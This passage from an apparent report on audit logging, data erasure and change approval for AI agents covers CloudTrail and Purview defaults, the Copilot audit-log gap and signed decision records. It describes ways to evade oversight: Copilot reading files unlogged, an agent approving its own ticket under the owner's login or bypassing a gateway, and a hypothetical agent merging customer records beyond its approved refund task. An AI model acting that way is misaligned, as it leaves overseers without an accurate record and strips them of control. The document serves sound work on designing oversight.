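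Deleting the text doesn't always make the entry anonymous either. Suppose the log contains the SHA-256 fingerprint of the phone number that the agent used to match customers 104 and 118. A ten-digit number has at most ten billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can calculate all their fingerprints and find the match. Anyone with a list of customers' email addresses can check them against a fingerprinted address in the same way. A plain fingerprint of guessable data can therefore still identify someone after the data is deleted, contrary to an EDPB summary (2025), which says that "the proof alone can't be used to identify anyone" at that point.

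The usual protection is to add a secret salt, a long random number, to the data before calculating the fingerprint, so that nobody without the salt can find the original by testing guesses. The EDPB still counts a salted fingerprint as personal data, but says that after the organization deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to the original. This assumes that the salt never leaked. The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which use a secret random value in a similar way. In the strongest kind, every possible original fits the remaining value equally well once the secret is gone, so even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the right one.

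The rest of the entry can also identify someone. If it still contains order number 7731 and the payment provider has that order under the customer's name, deleting the salt doesn't make the entry anonymous. Whether an entry is anonymous depends on the means of identification somebody is reasonably likely to use, which is partly a matter of judgment. The EDPB is consulting on new anonymization guidelines until October 30, 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

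An organization can also encrypt personal data and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. This can make copies unreadable even when the organization can't delete them one by one, as with old backups. The encrypted data remains personal data, and the EDPB warns that it could become readable again if someone breaks the encryption or already has a copy of the key. The EDPB generally advises against recording personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or hashed form.

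Another option is a redaction entry. The shop removes an address from an old entry and adds a new entry recording the time, the reason and the person who removed it. In an ordinary hash chain, removing the address would look like tampering. To avoid this, the shop can calculate each entry's fingerprint from salted fingerprints of its fields. It can then delete the address and its salt but keep that field's fingerprint, so the later links still match. The new entry shouldn't name the customer, because that would put her data back into the log.

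Appending an entry is enough for only some corrections. The EDPB accepts that a later transaction can sometimes correct an earlier one by canceling it, even though the earlier one stays visible. By contrast, redaction is a problem for a broker-dealer under Rule 17a-4, because it would prevent the firm from re-creating the original during the retention period.

Finally, the shop can let old entries expire. If it deletes entries 1 and 2 in the toy chain but keeps the fingerprint 197, it can still check entry 3. Expiry is easy to automate and removes data that nobody has asked to have erased, but a customer with a valid erasure request shouldn't have to wait for the data to expire.

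### Why destroying one key may not be enough

The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event, called the payload, and stores it outside the log. Each event has its own key, so the shop could let an auditor read three events without revealing the rest. But the recorder doesn't choose these keys at random. It calculates them from a single master secret with a key derivation function called HKDF:

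*K*ₜ = HKDF(master secret, number of group *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, identifier of event *i*)

Suppose the refund email is event 37 in group 5, and the shop destroys that event's key to honor an erasure request. The log still contains the event's identifier, and the function always gives the same result for the same inputs, so anyone with the master secret can recalculate *K*₅, then the email's key, and decrypt the email. Destroying the key therefore doesn't protect the email from the log's operator, who is the person most likely to have the master secret.

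Bindschaedler and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that deleting an event's key isn't enough, and that erasure requires destroying or re-wrapping the relevant key material for the group. But the group's key is also derived from the master secret, so anyone who holds the secret can recalculate it. Destroying the master secret would erase the event, but it would also make every other payload in the log unreadable. To erase only one event out of 10,000, the shop would have to re-encrypt the other 9,999 under a new secret and then destroy every copy of the old one.

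The shop can instead delete the encrypted email, which the recorder stores outside the log, but copies would remain in any backups the shop can't edit. A more reliable design would give each event its own random key, with no master secret that could regenerate it. At 32 bytes per key, 10,000 events would need 320 KB. The shop would then have to make sure that deleted keys don't survive in backups of the key table.

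Even then, a fingerprint of the readable payload would remain in the log. The design as described doesn't add a salt, so anyone who guessed the complete payload could confirm it. Guessing would be hard for a long email but easier for an event with a few predictable fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as a practical measure and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

### What an agent's email leaves in the log

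In an ordinary event store, a developer decides which personal data goes into each event. An online shop's "RefundEmailSent" event might contain only an order number, a customer number and a template number. The shop therefore knows where the customer's data is and can plan for its removal.

An agent writes its own email, so a log of its tool calls contains the address and the full text. It may also contain whatever the agent read beforehand. Suppose the agent looked up the customer's earlier messages. In one, she explained that she had noticed the double charge late because she was in the hospital. She also asked the shop to leave parcels with a neighbor and gave his name and phone number. The agent didn't need any of this for the refund, but it is now in the log as the result of a tool call. If the harness sends the conversation so far to the model at every step and logs each request in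 full, ten more steps add ten more copies.

The neighbor has no customer number, so the shop can't use one to find his data. Searching for his name would miss a note in which the agent called him "the man next door". The merge also means that data about the former customer 118 may now appear under number 104. Giving each customer a separate encryption key wouldn't solve this either, since one message can contain data about several people. This comparison is based on how the two kinds of log work, not on a count of the personal data in real logs.

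The shop can reduce the problem by logging less, but the details it leaves out may be the ones it needs to reconstruct a mistake or replay a run. A compromise is to keep two records. The first, kept for years, would contain the time, task, agent, order number, amount and a salted fingerprint of the full details. The second would hold the prompts, messages and email texts, encrypted with a random key for each task, and the shop would destroy the key after a few months. It could keep the key longer for a disputed task.

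If the customer complains a year later, the shop can show that the agent sent her an email and that the entry is unaltered, but it can no longer show what the email promised.

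## Cloud audit logs: what is recorded by default and what costs extra

So far the shop has decided what to log and how long to keep it. If it rents computing from a cloud provider, it also gets a log that the provider designed. The provider's systems write an entry when someone uses the shop's account to create a server or change a permission. The agent doesn't write these entries, so they could be the independent record needed to check the agent's own log. But the provider's default settings determine which changes get an entry, and logging some kinds costs extra.

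### One CloudTrail entry

CloudTrail records requests to AWS. According to AWS, each entry identifies who made the request, the service, the action, its parameters and the service's response. An entry also includes the time, the network address the request came from and, if the request failed, an error code. Later edits to the log can be detected using CloudTrail's digest files.

For example, the agent might want to save a copy of the customer table before it merges anyone. It first creates a bucket, which is a storage container in S3, Amazon's file storage service. With invented values, the entry could contain the following:

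| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Identity | The role "shop-agent", a set of permissions that a program takes on while it works |
| Action | Create a bucket, in S3 |
| Resource | The bucket "customer-copy-1" |
| Time | 13:52:10 |
| Source | The address of the server on which the agent runs |
| Response | The location of the new bucket |
| Error | None; if another customer already had a bucket of that name, a code for that problem |
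| Event ID | A unique identifier for this event |

The entry confirms that AWS created the bucket, but it doesn't contain the owner's instruction, her approval or the reason for the copy.

Like an outbox, CloudTrail occasionally delivers an event twice. Both copies have the same event ID, so a program can discard the duplicate.

### Management events and data events

By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as the creation of the new bucket, but not data events, such as the agent then saving customer data in it. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* defines management events as operations that set up or control resources, which also include managing permissions and setting up logging. Data events are operations on or within a resource, such as deleting a file from a bucket, changing an item in a table of DynamoDB, Amazon's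 database service, or running a function on Lambda, a service that runs code on request.

AWS logs management events for every account. Customers can view the last 90 days of them for free in the event history, which nobody can edit. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, a search covers one account and one geographic Region, and it can filter by only one attribute besides the time. The owner could search for everything the role "shop-agent" did or everything that happened to one bucket, but could not combine the two filters.

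To keep entries for longer, a customer has to create a trail, which copies them to a bucket. By default, the copies stay there until the customer deletes them. Stopping or deleting a trail doesn't affect the event history, so if an intruder or a careless agent switched off the shop's trail, the owner could still see the last 90 days of management events.

Even a new trail does not log data events by default. The customer has to choose which resources to cover and pay extra for the entries. AWS notes that data events are often high-volume, which is a reasonable argument for this default. A busy website may read the same product photos thousands of times an hour, and few owners would pay to log every read.

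The division between what is logged by default and what costs extra depends on what a request works on, regardless of whether it changes anything. Reading a photo and deleting a customer's row are both data events. A better default for a change record might be to log every write and make logging reads optional. For a small shop with a few hundred orders a day, this would add few entries.

Google Cloud has long made a similar division. It logs administrative changes automatically but leaves customers to turn on most logging of data access. Microsoft's log depends more on the customer's license. Purview Audit, which collects entries from Microsoft's online services, including email and file storage, comes in Standard and Premium tiers.

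| | AWS CloudTrail | Microsoft Purview Audit |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Thousands of kinds of user and administrator activity |
| Off by default and charged | Data events; activity on private network connections | Use of AI applications from other companies |
| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days |
| Longer retention | As long as the customer keeps the files from a trail | One year for the main services with Premium; up to 10 years with an additional license for each user |

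The 10-year option doesn't apply to existing entries, so a firm that buys it when a dispute begins can't use it to preserve the entries in question.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In 2023, Microsoft still included MailItemsAccessed, one of its most useful kinds of audit log entry, only with its more expensive licenses. The entry records that a user or program accessed items in a mailbox. In mid-June, a US federal agency noticed MailItemsAccessed entries with the ID of an application that didn't normally access the agency's mail, and alerted Microsoft and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

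According to CISA and the FBI (2023), in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, Microsoft then found that intruders had acquired one of its signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has signed in. The intruders had copied unclassified email from a small number of accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and describes it as based in China.

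The intruders used the forged tokens to impersonate real users, so the user's name in an entry gave little reason for suspicion. The agency recognized the intrusion because it had the entries and knew which applications usually opened its mail. CISA and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other audit log or event that would have detected the activity. One may still have existed, but Microsoft, which knows its own logs best, contributed to the advisory.

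Microsoft generates Premium audit entries only for users who already have the license, so an agency without it couldn't have bought the missing history after learning of the attack.

CISA then announced that Microsoft would make expanded logs available to all federal civilian agencies using Purview Audit, whatever their license. Microsoft would turn the logs on automatically and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The 180-day period also applies to Standard customers generally, for entries generated since October 17, 2023. In the announcement, CISA repeated its principle that technology companies should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration". AWS's data events don't meet that standard, because they require both an extra charge and additional configuration.

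Federal agencies must keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive, in total about five times the 180-day Standard default.

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about who gets mail access entries. The text still lists them among the benefits of Premium, but the table of Premium features includes only one detail of the MailItemsAccessed entry, the sensitivity label of the message. This suggests that the entry now comes with Standard. A customer who depends on it could check by opening a message and looking for an entry.

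### Microsoft's lost logs

Even a log that a customer has turned on can have gaps. Late on September 2, 2024, some of Microsoft's log collection programs began to malfunction when uploading data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for a different bug in the log collection service triggered the fault. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* adds that Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and periodically restarted the affected programs or servers as a workaround.

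Business Insider saw a notice to customers that gave September 19 as the end of the fault. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* reported that the disruption lasted until early October. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks.

A Microsoft vice president, John Sheehan, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back the change and informed all affected customers. Microsoft also said that a security compromise had not caused the fault, but customers who wanted to check whether anyone had broken into their accounts during those weeks had incomplete logs.

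The services kept running the whole time, whereas a database with a write-ahead log would have stopped. Cloud providers have good reason to let work continue, since otherwise every logging fault would also be an outage. The shop could be stricter about an agent's riskier actions. If its software can't save the log entry for an intended refund, it can hold the refund until the log works again, and the customer only has to wait a little longer.

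### The Copilot gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. He found that users could create a gap in Microsoft's audit log by phrasing a request in a certain way. Normally, when Copilot summarizes a file, the log shows that it accessed the file on the user's behalf.

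Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that if he asked Copilot not to link to the file it read, the audit log was empty. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files undetected. Korman first noticed the problem by chance, so ordinary users may have caused such gaps without knowing it.

Descriptions of the gap differ. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that existed but lacked the file's name. Either way, a firm checking who had read its salary list could have searched for the file's name and missed Copilot's access. The problem may have been at least a year old, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI company, described it at a security conference in August 2024.

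Korman reported the gap to Microsoft, which told him it would release a full fix on August 17. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot afterward with a similar request, the audit log entry listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

According to Korman, Microsoft told him on August 14 that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to assign the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier for security vulnerabilities. He quotes its first explanation, that Copilot would receive the fix automatically and customers didn't have to do anything. When he objected, Microsoft said it had classified the flaw as "important", not "critical".

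The first explanation conflicts with a policy Microsoft had published a year earlier. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the Microsoft Security Response Center promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. Korman concedes that the "important" classification does fit that policy.

The underlying disagreement is about what customers need to do after such a flaw. Microsoft had repaired Copilot, so nobody had to install anything, but the repair didn't add the missing details to old log entries. A hospital that had used the log to check who had read patient files might have to review its conclusions, and it could do so only if it knew about the gap. The CVE program's rules, which Microsoft quotes in its policy, also recommend assigning a CVE number when a flaw requires others to assess their risk, and Korman argues that this flaw did.

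Most public information about how Microsoft handled the case comes from Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists his article as its only report and uses "reportedly" throughout.

Changes to the agents themselves have also gone unlogged. Datadog, a company that sells log monitoring, tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents (Knowles, 2026, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*). The testers made changes that Microsoft documents as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. They found none for altering an agent's login settings, altering the settings for its detailed activity log, sharing the agent or publishing a new version.

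Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous visitors, switched off the log of their conversations and extracted the agent's data, and the security team would have had no record of the changes. Microsoft fixed all four entries by October 2025, but two later became unreliable. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

### Telling the agent from the person

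An agent that borrows the owner's login appears in a cloud log under her name. A shared role causes a similar problem. If the shop's website, nightly backup and agent all use the same role, their entries all carry that role's name, and the owner can't tell from the name which of them deleted a bucket. The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own role, as in the bucket example. The entries then identify the agent, though not the person who gave it the task.

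AWS Config keeps a history of how a customer's resources were configured, which lets the customer compare states before and after a change. But AWS warns that if several users change one resource in quick succession, the service may store only the final configuration, and it may be impossible to work out who changed what. This could happen if an agent and its owner adjusted the same setting within a few seconds.

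Microsoft's audit entries for its own AI products record the person and the agent separately, with columns for the user's name and type and another for the agent's ID. According to Microsoft's guide to these entries, they can also contain the agent's name and version, the application, the model, and the files, emails or other resources that Copilot accessed. Each resource has fields for whether Copilot read, created or modified it, whether the action succeeded, and whether Microsoft detected hidden instructions in it. An entry could therefore show that the owner made a request to an agent called SalesAgent, which modified a price list.

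When an employee opens a file directly, the log records a FileAccessed entry, but when Copilot reads it for her, it records a CopilotInteraction entry instead. Korman considers this correct because the employee didn't open the file herself. However, an auditor who searched only for FileAccessed entries would miss everything Copilot read.

Microsoft includes audit log entries for its own AI products, such as Copilot, in the Standard tier. For AI applications from other companies, the customer has to turn on logging and pay per entry. Microsoft keeps these entries for 180 days.

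Coverage of administrators' actions is also uneven. Microsoft (2025) announced that from late 2025 it would log by default when administrators deploy or update Copilot agents or change their settings. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) found log entries for some of the agents he had blocked, but none for those prebuilt by Microsoft or those in SharePoint, its file-sharing service.

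An outside agent that signs in as the owner may leave log entries that differ from the owner's own only in the application ID. The federal agency noticed the Storm-0558 intruders by their application ID, but it had to know which applications were normal. An owner who often uses new applications might not notice an unfamiliar ID.

### The shop's job under default settings

If the shop keeps its customers and orders in DynamoDB tables and CloudTrail still has its default settings, the job described at the beginning would leave very little in the log.

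| Step | Entry in CloudTrail by default? | Where the owner could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a bucket for a copy of the customer table | Yes | The event history, for 90 days |
| Save the copy in the bucket | No | Data events for the bucket, if she had turned them on |
| Move orders 7412, 7563 and 7698 to customer 104 | No | Data events for the orders table, if she had turned them on |
| Delete customer 118 | No | Data events for the customer table, if she had turned them on |
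| Refund $48.00 on order 7731 | No | The payment provider's list |
| Email the customer | No | The mail service's records |
| Refund $20.00 on order 7802, which times out | No | The payment provider's list |

The log has an entry for only one step, and the owner never asked for that step. She could turn on data events for both tables before the next job. The log would then record the agent's requests, and the agent could not leave them out, but the requests may not include the old values.

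If the shop ran PostgreSQL on a rented server instead, data events wouldn't cover the merge either, because the agent would send its changes directly to the database and AWS would receive no API request that it could log.

AWS takes no part in the refunds or the email, so CloudTrail does not record them. CloudTrail Lake, its search service, can store events from other systems alongside AWS's own, so the owner could search everything in one place. Any mistakes in the events supplied by the shop's software would be stored too.

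### What a missing entry means

A month after the job, the owner might search the event history for the deletion of customer 118 and find nothing. She could conclude that the agent had left the customer alone. But an empty result has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | How the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The agent never deleted the customer | Rule out the other three explanations |
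| No coverage | Data events were off, or she searched the wrong Region | Look up the settings that applied on the day of the job |
| Expiry | She is looking for the bucket's creation on day 91 | Compare the date with the retention period |
| Fault | The provider's software failed to save the entry | Look for notices from the provider, and test the log |

AWS delivers no log files to a customer's bucket if the account had no activity or if the customer has set the bucket's permissions incorrectly, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. The shop could avoid this confusion in its own record of its agents by adding an entry at regular intervals, perhaps every hour, even when nothing has happened.

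Coverage can also change during a retention period. AWS sometimes adds new kinds of events to CloudTrail, and warns that a full 90 days of them won't be available until 90 days after they are added. An owner who finds one of these events in last week's log might wrongly assume that CloudTrail was also recording them two months ago.

For these reasons, a change record should state its own coverage. The statement for the shop's job could contain:

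- Covered: all management events in the shop's AWS account, in every Region
- Not covered: changes to items in tables, files in buckets, refunds and emails
- Retention: 90 days
- Known gaps: none reported as of the date of the statement
- Last test: a test bucket created at 13:50, whose entry arrived at 13:54

An auditor needs this information to draw any conclusion from a missing entry, such as the missing grant in Zhao's example of the email to a press address.

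A statement of what a log covers can be wrong. Microsoft's documentation listed Copilot Studio changes as logged when they left no entries, which Datadog discovered by making each change and checking the log. The shop could do the same before each job. For example, its software could edit a dummy customer and hold the merge until the entry arrives. CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes, so the delay would be short. The test would show only that this kind of entry was arriving at the time, but the shop can't confirm even that from the settings page.

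Providers could record known gaps in the log itself. Microsoft notified customers about the log losses of September 2024, but a notice to an administrator may not reach the person who investigates an incident months later. An entry listing the affected dates and services would appear in a search of that period. Without one, an investigator could mistake missing records for a lack of activity.

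## Change tickets: linking a change to its approval

The CloudTrail entry for the new bucket shows who created it and when, but not whether anyone had approved it. IT departments record approval separately, in change tickets. A change ticket is a form in which one person proposes a change to a system, another approves or refuses it, and whoever carries it out notes the result. The rules for handling these tickets are called change management.

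GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), part of the Government Accountability Office's audit manual, has auditors check whether a US federal agency authorizes, analyzes, tests and approves planned changes before making them. IRS's *IRM 2.125.1* (2026), a US tax agency policy, requires staff to record and track all changes in an approved system so that anyone can trace them from start to finish. CMS's *Change Management*, from the agency that runs Medicare, quotes advice to keep approvals for at least as long as the system is in use, in case someone later asks why or when it changed.

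If the shop used tickets, the one for the refunds might contain the following:

| Part of the ticket | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund orders that the shop charged twice |
| Risk rating | Medium, because money leaves the shop but each amount is small |
| Approver | The owner |
| Time | Monday, 13:00 to 15:00 |
| Back-out plan (how to reverse the change if it goes wrong) | Ask the customer to pay again |
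| Implementation note | Order 7731: $48.00 refunded. Order 7802: $20.00, outcome unknown |
| Later review | Compare the note with the payment provider's list after a week |

IT departments usually distinguish three kinds of change. A normal change goes through the whole process, which may include review by a change advisory board (CAB). A standard change is a routine, low-risk type of change, such as adding a user account, that the organization has approved in advance. An emergency change can't wait for the usual steps, so under GAO's manual, staff complete them shortly afterward, including testing and approval. Administrators also periodically check the logs to confirm that every emergency change has received final approval, partly because such changes often involve much broader access than usual.

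O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that the forms and meetings in the Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a widely used set of guidelines, were designed for large, infrequent changes. They suit agents poorly because an agent may make dozens of small changes in a few minutes.

### Checking in both directions

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made publicly traded companies responsible for their controls over financial reporting. Since a change to accounting software can alter the reported figures, auditors check the tickets for such changes. They can start from a system-generated list of changes and look for a ticket for each one, which reveals changes nobody approved. Or they can start from the tickets and look for the changes, which reveals approved work that nobody did or that differs from what was approved.

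Suppose the owner's ticket covered only refunds and listed four orders, and the agent also merged the customers. The comparison could look like this:

| What the systems show | What the ticket approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $48.00 refunded on order 7731 | $48.00 | Match |
| $20.00 refunded on order 7802 | $20.00 | Match |
| $15.00 refunded on order 7840 | $5.00 | Done differently |
| No refund on order 7855 | $12.00 | Not done |
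| Customer 118 merged into 104 | Nothing | Not approved |

An auditor who started from the ticket would miss the merge, and one who started from the changes would miss order 7855. The source of the list of changes also matters, because the agent's own log records the refund on order 7802 as failed.

Getting a full list of changes is often the hardest part. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns auditors that testing only the tickets in the ticketing system may not be enough. Some tickets never led to a change in the live system, so auditors must find out which source has the complete list. In *System generated listing of changes from Production Servers for SOX testing*, a member of a forum for security professionals calls the comparison a "simple concept but hard to do for all environments". The member's company had been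 giving its auditors last-modified dates, which the audit firm no longer accepted. A last-modified date shows only the latest change, so auditors can miss earlier ones.

For the shop, the list would have to combine the database's change stream, the provider's refunds and the mail service's records. Matching changes to tickets is easier if each change carries its ticket's number, which the shop's software could save in the same transaction. But the agent could attach the refund ticket's number to the merge, so an auditor also has to compare the contents of each change with its ticket. Unified Compliance, a catalog of controls, includes this step: "Examine all changes to ensure they correspond with the change request."

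### Whether approval prevents failures

The best-known evidence on this question comes from DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey by a research program on how organizations build and run software. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their organization had a formal process requiring an outside body, such as a CAB or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. The survey found no evidence that a more formal process went with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause problems in live use.

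The result for failures is more informative here than the 2.6 figure, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a board slows work almost by definition. The researchers also found support in their data for one explanation of how approval could make changes riskier. More approvals slow a team down, so it releases larger batches less often, and a large batch can do more damage at once.

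Earlier surveys gave a similar result. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, published by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*. The book's analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017 found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate. According to one sentence in the 2019 report, earlier research found a negative correlation between the two, which would mean that approval went with fewer failures. This contradicts the rest of the report and is probably a wording mistake.

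However, these surveys can't show that approval is useless. DORA notes that organizations often add approvals after problems with their releases. If so, organizations with more failures would tend to have stricter boards, and the boards could look ineffective even if they helped.

For *Implementing Technology Change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority analyzed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Major changes received more scrutiny, but 3.8% of them led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Outside finance, the City of Las Vegas's board rejected 2 of the 540 requests it considered in 2019, according to the Las Vegas City Auditor's Office.

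The FCA concluded that the approval rates raised doubts about CABs as a safeguard. The rates are weak evidence on their own, since staff may improve or withdraw a poor proposal before the meeting. The higher incident rate isn't evidence against the boards either, because major changes are riskier to begin with. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also did better, as in DORA's surveys.

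An older study, the IT Process Institute's *IT Controls Performance Study*, surveyed 98 organizations and found that those using a core set of 21 controls had a 12% to 26% higher change success rate. In *A Checklist for Process Improvement Metrics that Matter*, Kim (2007) names two controls that high performers had and others lacked: monitoring for unauthorized changes and set consequences for making them intentionally. Kim co-founded the institute and was chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sells software for detecting changes, so he had a commercial interest in the result. He also co-wrote *Accelerate*, so his doubts about outside approval didn't extend to all change controls.

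This evidence is a reason for the shop to spend more effort on finding changes without a ticket than on adding approvers. However, the studies covered teams of people changing software, and none of those people were supervising an agent.

### Approval as a safeguard against one person acting alone

Supporters of approval can reply that it helps prevent fraud as well as failures. Suppose an employee changes the refund software so that it sends a few dollars a day to his own card. The change causes no failure, so it wouldn't count toward the change fail rate. Many rules therefore require separation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. The approval also records who accepted responsibility for the change.

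DORA accepts this purpose but disputes the method. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with the approval recorded in the tool the team already uses. The 2019 report adds automatic limits, such as blocking a change that would raise computing costs above a certain amount, even if a colleague has approved it. This seems a good model for agents, since a program can check every action against a limit, however many there are.

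Separation of duties within a tool depends on the tool's settings. Sathyanarayanan describes a common flaw in which engineers can set the required number of reviewers to zero and then release their own changes. He recommends requiring a second administrator to approve changes to such rules and alerting all administrators when a rule changes.

Approval records can also disappear. Sathyanarayanan notes that some organizations approve changes in chat and delete the messages after 60 to 90 days. According to Octopus Deploy, organizations that followed the process can still fail an audit because they can't find the evidence.

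An agent that uses the owner's login could open a ticket, approve it and make the change itself. The ticket would name the owner as the approver, so an auditor would see nothing wrong. The approval therefore has to go through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on the owner's phone with a separate login.

### What an approval covers

A ticket for a conventional change can describe the steps that people or programs will follow, but a request to an agent usually describes an outcome and leaves the agent to choose the steps. A ticket that reads "refund orders charged twice" may not make clear whether the agent is allowed to merge customers 104 and 118.

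The refund doesn't require a merge, because the agent could compare the two customers' payments without changing either record and then refund one of them. The merge also has consequences that the owner didn't consider when she approved refunds, such as the loss of customer 118's notes. There is still a case that her approval covers the merge. An assistant sent to fix a problem may normally do whatever the job requires, and the agent may have discovered only by combining the records that one person had paid for the same order under both numbers. A reasonable rule would be that an approval covers reading whatever the task needs, but covers a change only if the ticket names it or the approved outcome is impossible without it. Applying the rule still takes judgment, which is a reason not to leave it to the agent.

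The owner can reduce the need for judgment by approving something more specific:

| Approval | What software can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund orders charged twice" | Almost nothing | Which orders, which amounts and which other steps |
| Refunds of up to $50.00 each and $200.00 in total, where the provider lists two identical charges, until 15:00 | The amounts, the charges and the time | Whether a customer meant to buy the same thing twice |
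| Refund $20.00 on order 7802, once, until 15:00 | Every detail of the request | Whether the shop really charged twice |

The middle row is a standard change with limits. Organizations usually approve a type of change in advance because people carry it out the same way each time. An agent may not, so the approval has to limit the results instead of relying on familiar steps. It should also name the agent's version, because an organization that uses a supplier's agent might not learn that the supplier has replaced the model. Most firms in the FCA's review didn't effectively track changes made by their suppliers.

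The method in the last row ties the approval to exact parameters. When the owner approves the refund, a gateway between the agent and the payment provider computes a fingerprint of the action, order number, amount and recipient. When the agent sends the request, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and refuses the request if the two differ, as they would if the agent had changed $20.00 to $200.00. The gateway has to show the owner the same details that it fingerprints, or she might authorize a different refund from the one she meant to approve.

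Even if an approval specifies the exact parameters, the situation can change before the agent acts. If an employee refunds order 7802 by hand at 13:59, the agent's request at 14:00 still matches its approval, and the customer gets the money twice. So the gateway should also check a condition just before it acts, such as whether the provider still lists two charges and no refund.

An approval for one refund should work only once, but the agent may need to retry the request after a timeout. If the gateway counts each attempt as a use, the agent can't safely retry the refund on order 7802. If the gateway allows any number of attempts, one with a new idempotency key could pay the customer twice. The approval can instead include the key, which allows repeated attempts at the same refund but not a second refund.

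Plans also change after approval. Suppose the agent discovers that the second charge on order 7802 was $22.00. It should ask for a new approval and let the old one expire, even though the difference is small, because otherwise somebody has to decide which differences need a new approval. If it asks too often, the owner may start approving by rote. A system such as Cordon, which holds an agent's outside actions until the end of the task, could let the owner approve the finished list instead of a plan that may change, except for steps whose results the agent needs to continue.

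Approvals may also limit when a change can happen. HCL Software's *Change Management* describes a ticketing product that warns a planner if any part of the scheduled work falls outside the approved maintenance window or overlaps a change freeze. The check applies to the schedule, but an agent's task may take much longer than planned. If the shop's window closes at 15:00 and the agent has moved two of customer 118's three orders, stopping it immediately would leave the merge half done. The gateway should let the agent finish or reverse a step it has begun, but not start another.

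### Recording decisions as well as actions

The refund on order 7855 was approved but never made, so an ordinary log of the agent's actions would have no entry for it. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording decisions to cover such cases. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its listed author, Bradley B, submitted it individually. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

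Under the proposal, the software that decides whether an agent may act signs a record of every decision, including refusals. If the shop's gateway had checked each step against the ticket, its records might have included these:

| Time | Decision record |
|---|---|
| 13:55 | Granted: refund $20.00 on order 7802, once, until 15:00 |
| 13:55 | Granted: refund $12.00 on order 7855, once, until 15:00 |
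| 13:58 | Refused: merge customer 118 into 104, not covered by the ticket |
| 15:00 | Expired unused: refund on order 7855 |

The refusal shows that the agent attempted something outside its task, which the owner might want to know even if nothing happened. It shows that nothing happened only if the gateway is the only route to the customer table, a deployment B calls "fail-closed". If the agent also has the database password, it could merge the customers anyway, and the refusal would be misleading.

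B also proposes adding an entry whenever a request enters a state that someone may need to know about, such as waiting for approval. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a request is still waiting or was never made. The entry can't show whether anyone is working on the request.

The most useful part of the draft is about whether approval came before the change. Suppose the shop's approval and the provider's refund both name order 7802 and $20.00. B calls this agreement between records correspondence. It doesn't establish precedence, meaning that the approval came first, because the owner could have approved the refund an hour later to tidy up the file. Later approval is legitimate for an emergency change, but the record should show that it came afterward.

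Clocks at two companies are weak evidence of order because each company controls its own. B's alternative is to create an unpredictable value at approval and make the action impossible without it. If the provider's record of the refund includes that value, the refund must have come after the approval. The shop could try this with its idempotency key, provided the key is a long random number created at approval. The key R-7802 in the earlier example wouldn't work, because anyone could have guessed it in advance. The provider would still accept refunds with other keys, so this would prove the order only for refunds that carry the approved key.

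The value must work only once and must expire, or an old approval could justify a new refund. B wants the deadline to follow from a rule set in advance, such as three times the expected duration, so that nobody can choose it later to excuse a delay. He also says the model doesn't cover systems that never ask for permission.

### A supervisor that logs every proposal

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, a design in which agents can't change shared data. Each agent sees only part of the data and proposes changes to a supervisor that sees all of it. Sterling calls the supervisor a meta-agent, but it checks a fixed list of rules and doesn't need a language model to decide.

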